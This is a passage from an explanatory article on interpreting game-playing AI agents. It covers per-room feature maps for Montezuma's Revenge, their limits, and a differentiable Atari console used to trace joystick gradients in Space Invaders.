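The first level of the exploration game Montezuma's Revenge has 24 rooms, so an average over the whole game would mix unrelated layouts. Lintunen and Machado sorted the frames by room and made one map per room that combined all the features. In the three rooms they show, the bright areas included keys, doors, skulls, laser gates and parts of the status display. Lintunen and Machado suggest that the features respond to bottlenecks, the few places or events that let the agent pass from one part of the game to another.

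This reading is weaker than the one for Freeway. Hilton's method gives no weight to a pixel that never varies, so the fixed walls and floors of a room would stay dark even if the features were very sensitive to them. Keys disappear, doors open, skulls move and gates switch on and off, so they are among the few things in a room that could have lit up. Ordinary principal component analysis of the same frames, which ignores the network, would show how much of the map comes from this variation alone. Removing a key from the game and measuring the features would test the reading more directly.

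### A console with known wiring

All these tests compare a map with an agent whose inner workings nobody fully knows. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) partly avoid this problem by using a system whose wiring is completely known. They rebuilt the Atari console in software so that gradients can pass through it, from the joystick and memory to the screen. Their version exactly reproduces the screens and memory of a standard emulator in 64 games.

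In Space Invaders, the joystick moves the player's cannon, but the plain gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick was zero everywhere. The console stores the cannon's position as a whole number, so a tiny change to the joystick signal doesn't move it. Maier and colleagues replaced the jump between positions with a smooth transition when calculating the gradient, and all of the gradient for "right" then fell on the cannon. The new map correctly shows what the joystick controls, though it is the gradient of a smoothed approximation of the console.

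The researchers have so far tested only the console. Connecting a trained agent to it would let them trace effects from the joystick through the game to the agent's next decision, but the agent's network would still be just as hard to check.
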